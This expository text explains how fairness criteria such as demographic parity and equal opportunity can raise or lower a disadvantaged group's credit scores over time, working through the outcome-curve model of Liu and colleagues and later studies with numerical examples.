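In their simulations, repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting took away 150. A loan therefore helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at 80%. Borrowers whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80% would benefit on average from loans that the bank does not want to make.

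Suppose group A has 1,000 members. Of these, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 700 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

| Share of group A that gets a loan | Average change in score across group A |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 |
| 30% | +9.00 |
| 50% | +1.50 |
| 60% | −2.25 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship between a group's lending rate and the change in its average score the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as new borrowers benefit on average and falls once they do not. Without a fairness criterion, the bank lends to 10% of group A. This is less lending than would help the group most, but it does not lower the group's average score. In the model, the same is true whenever the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' own interests require.

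Now suppose group B has 10,000 members, 60% with a 90% chance of repaying and the rest with a 50% chance. Under demographic parity, the bank has to lend to the same share of both groups. It makes so much money from group B that it prefers to lend to 60% of each and accept losses on group A. So many members of group A then default that the group's average score falls. Equal opportunity does even more harm in this example, because the bank has to lend to about 68% of group A to approve the same share of repayers in both groups.

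If the groups were the same size, demographic parity would work very well. Losses on group A would matter more to the bank, so it would lend to 30% of each group, which is the best rate for group A. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that either criterion can improve the protected group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Harm from lending too much is most likely when the protected group is small.

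Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the protected group. If that group contains a few very safe borrowers and many very risky ones, the bank may already approve a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other, even though it approves fewer people from it overall. Equalising those shares can then reduce lending to the protected group further.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested its model on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not lower it, and its effect was close to that of unconstrained lending. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that no rule caused a decline. The model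 assumed how much repayment or default would change a borrower's score, so these results show that harm is possible with realistic data, not how often it happens.

The case for a fairness constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates the protected group's ability to repay. The bank then lends too little to the group, so extra loans are more likely to help. A regulator would need to know how accurate the scores are before predicting whether demographic parity would help or hurt.

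Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and maximising the protected group's average improvement, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank loses. In the example, the bank would lend to 30% of group A if the limit allowed it. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method for learning these effects from past decisions and their results, although selective labels are a problem here too.

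Long-term effects can also favour fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied a lender that chooses its thresholds by minimising

(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight on fairness. On past data, a higher λ reduces unfairness only at a cost to the lender. But each policy changes the people who apply next time. Suppose unfairness means the losses of the worse-off group, and a loan to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person cheaper to serve later than a rejection would. Then every λ below some positive level is a mistake for both sides, because a higher weight would have left the lender no worse off and the outcome no less fair, with at least one of them better.

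This is compatible with the harm that Liu and colleagues found. In the example, the bank's first extra loans went to people with a 75% chance of repaying, who gained from them on average. The harm came later, when the bank lent to people with a 50% chance. A modest move past the break-even point can help both the bank and its borrowers, even where full demographic parity hurts them.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender judged by how many applicants it misclassifies may do better because applicants have become less likely to repay. Any decision about someone with a 50% chance of repaying is wrong half the time. If a burdensome debt lowers that chance to 20%, rejecting the person is wrong only 20% of the time, so the lender's accuracy improves even though the borrower's prospects have declined.

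Judging a fairness criterion by its effects requires someone to decide which effects count. Liu and colleagues used a group's average credit score, which can rise while some of its members are ruined. The average also leaves out what people do with the money. A borrower who defaults after paying for an operation might still be glad of the loan, though a bank that maximised credit scores would have refused it.
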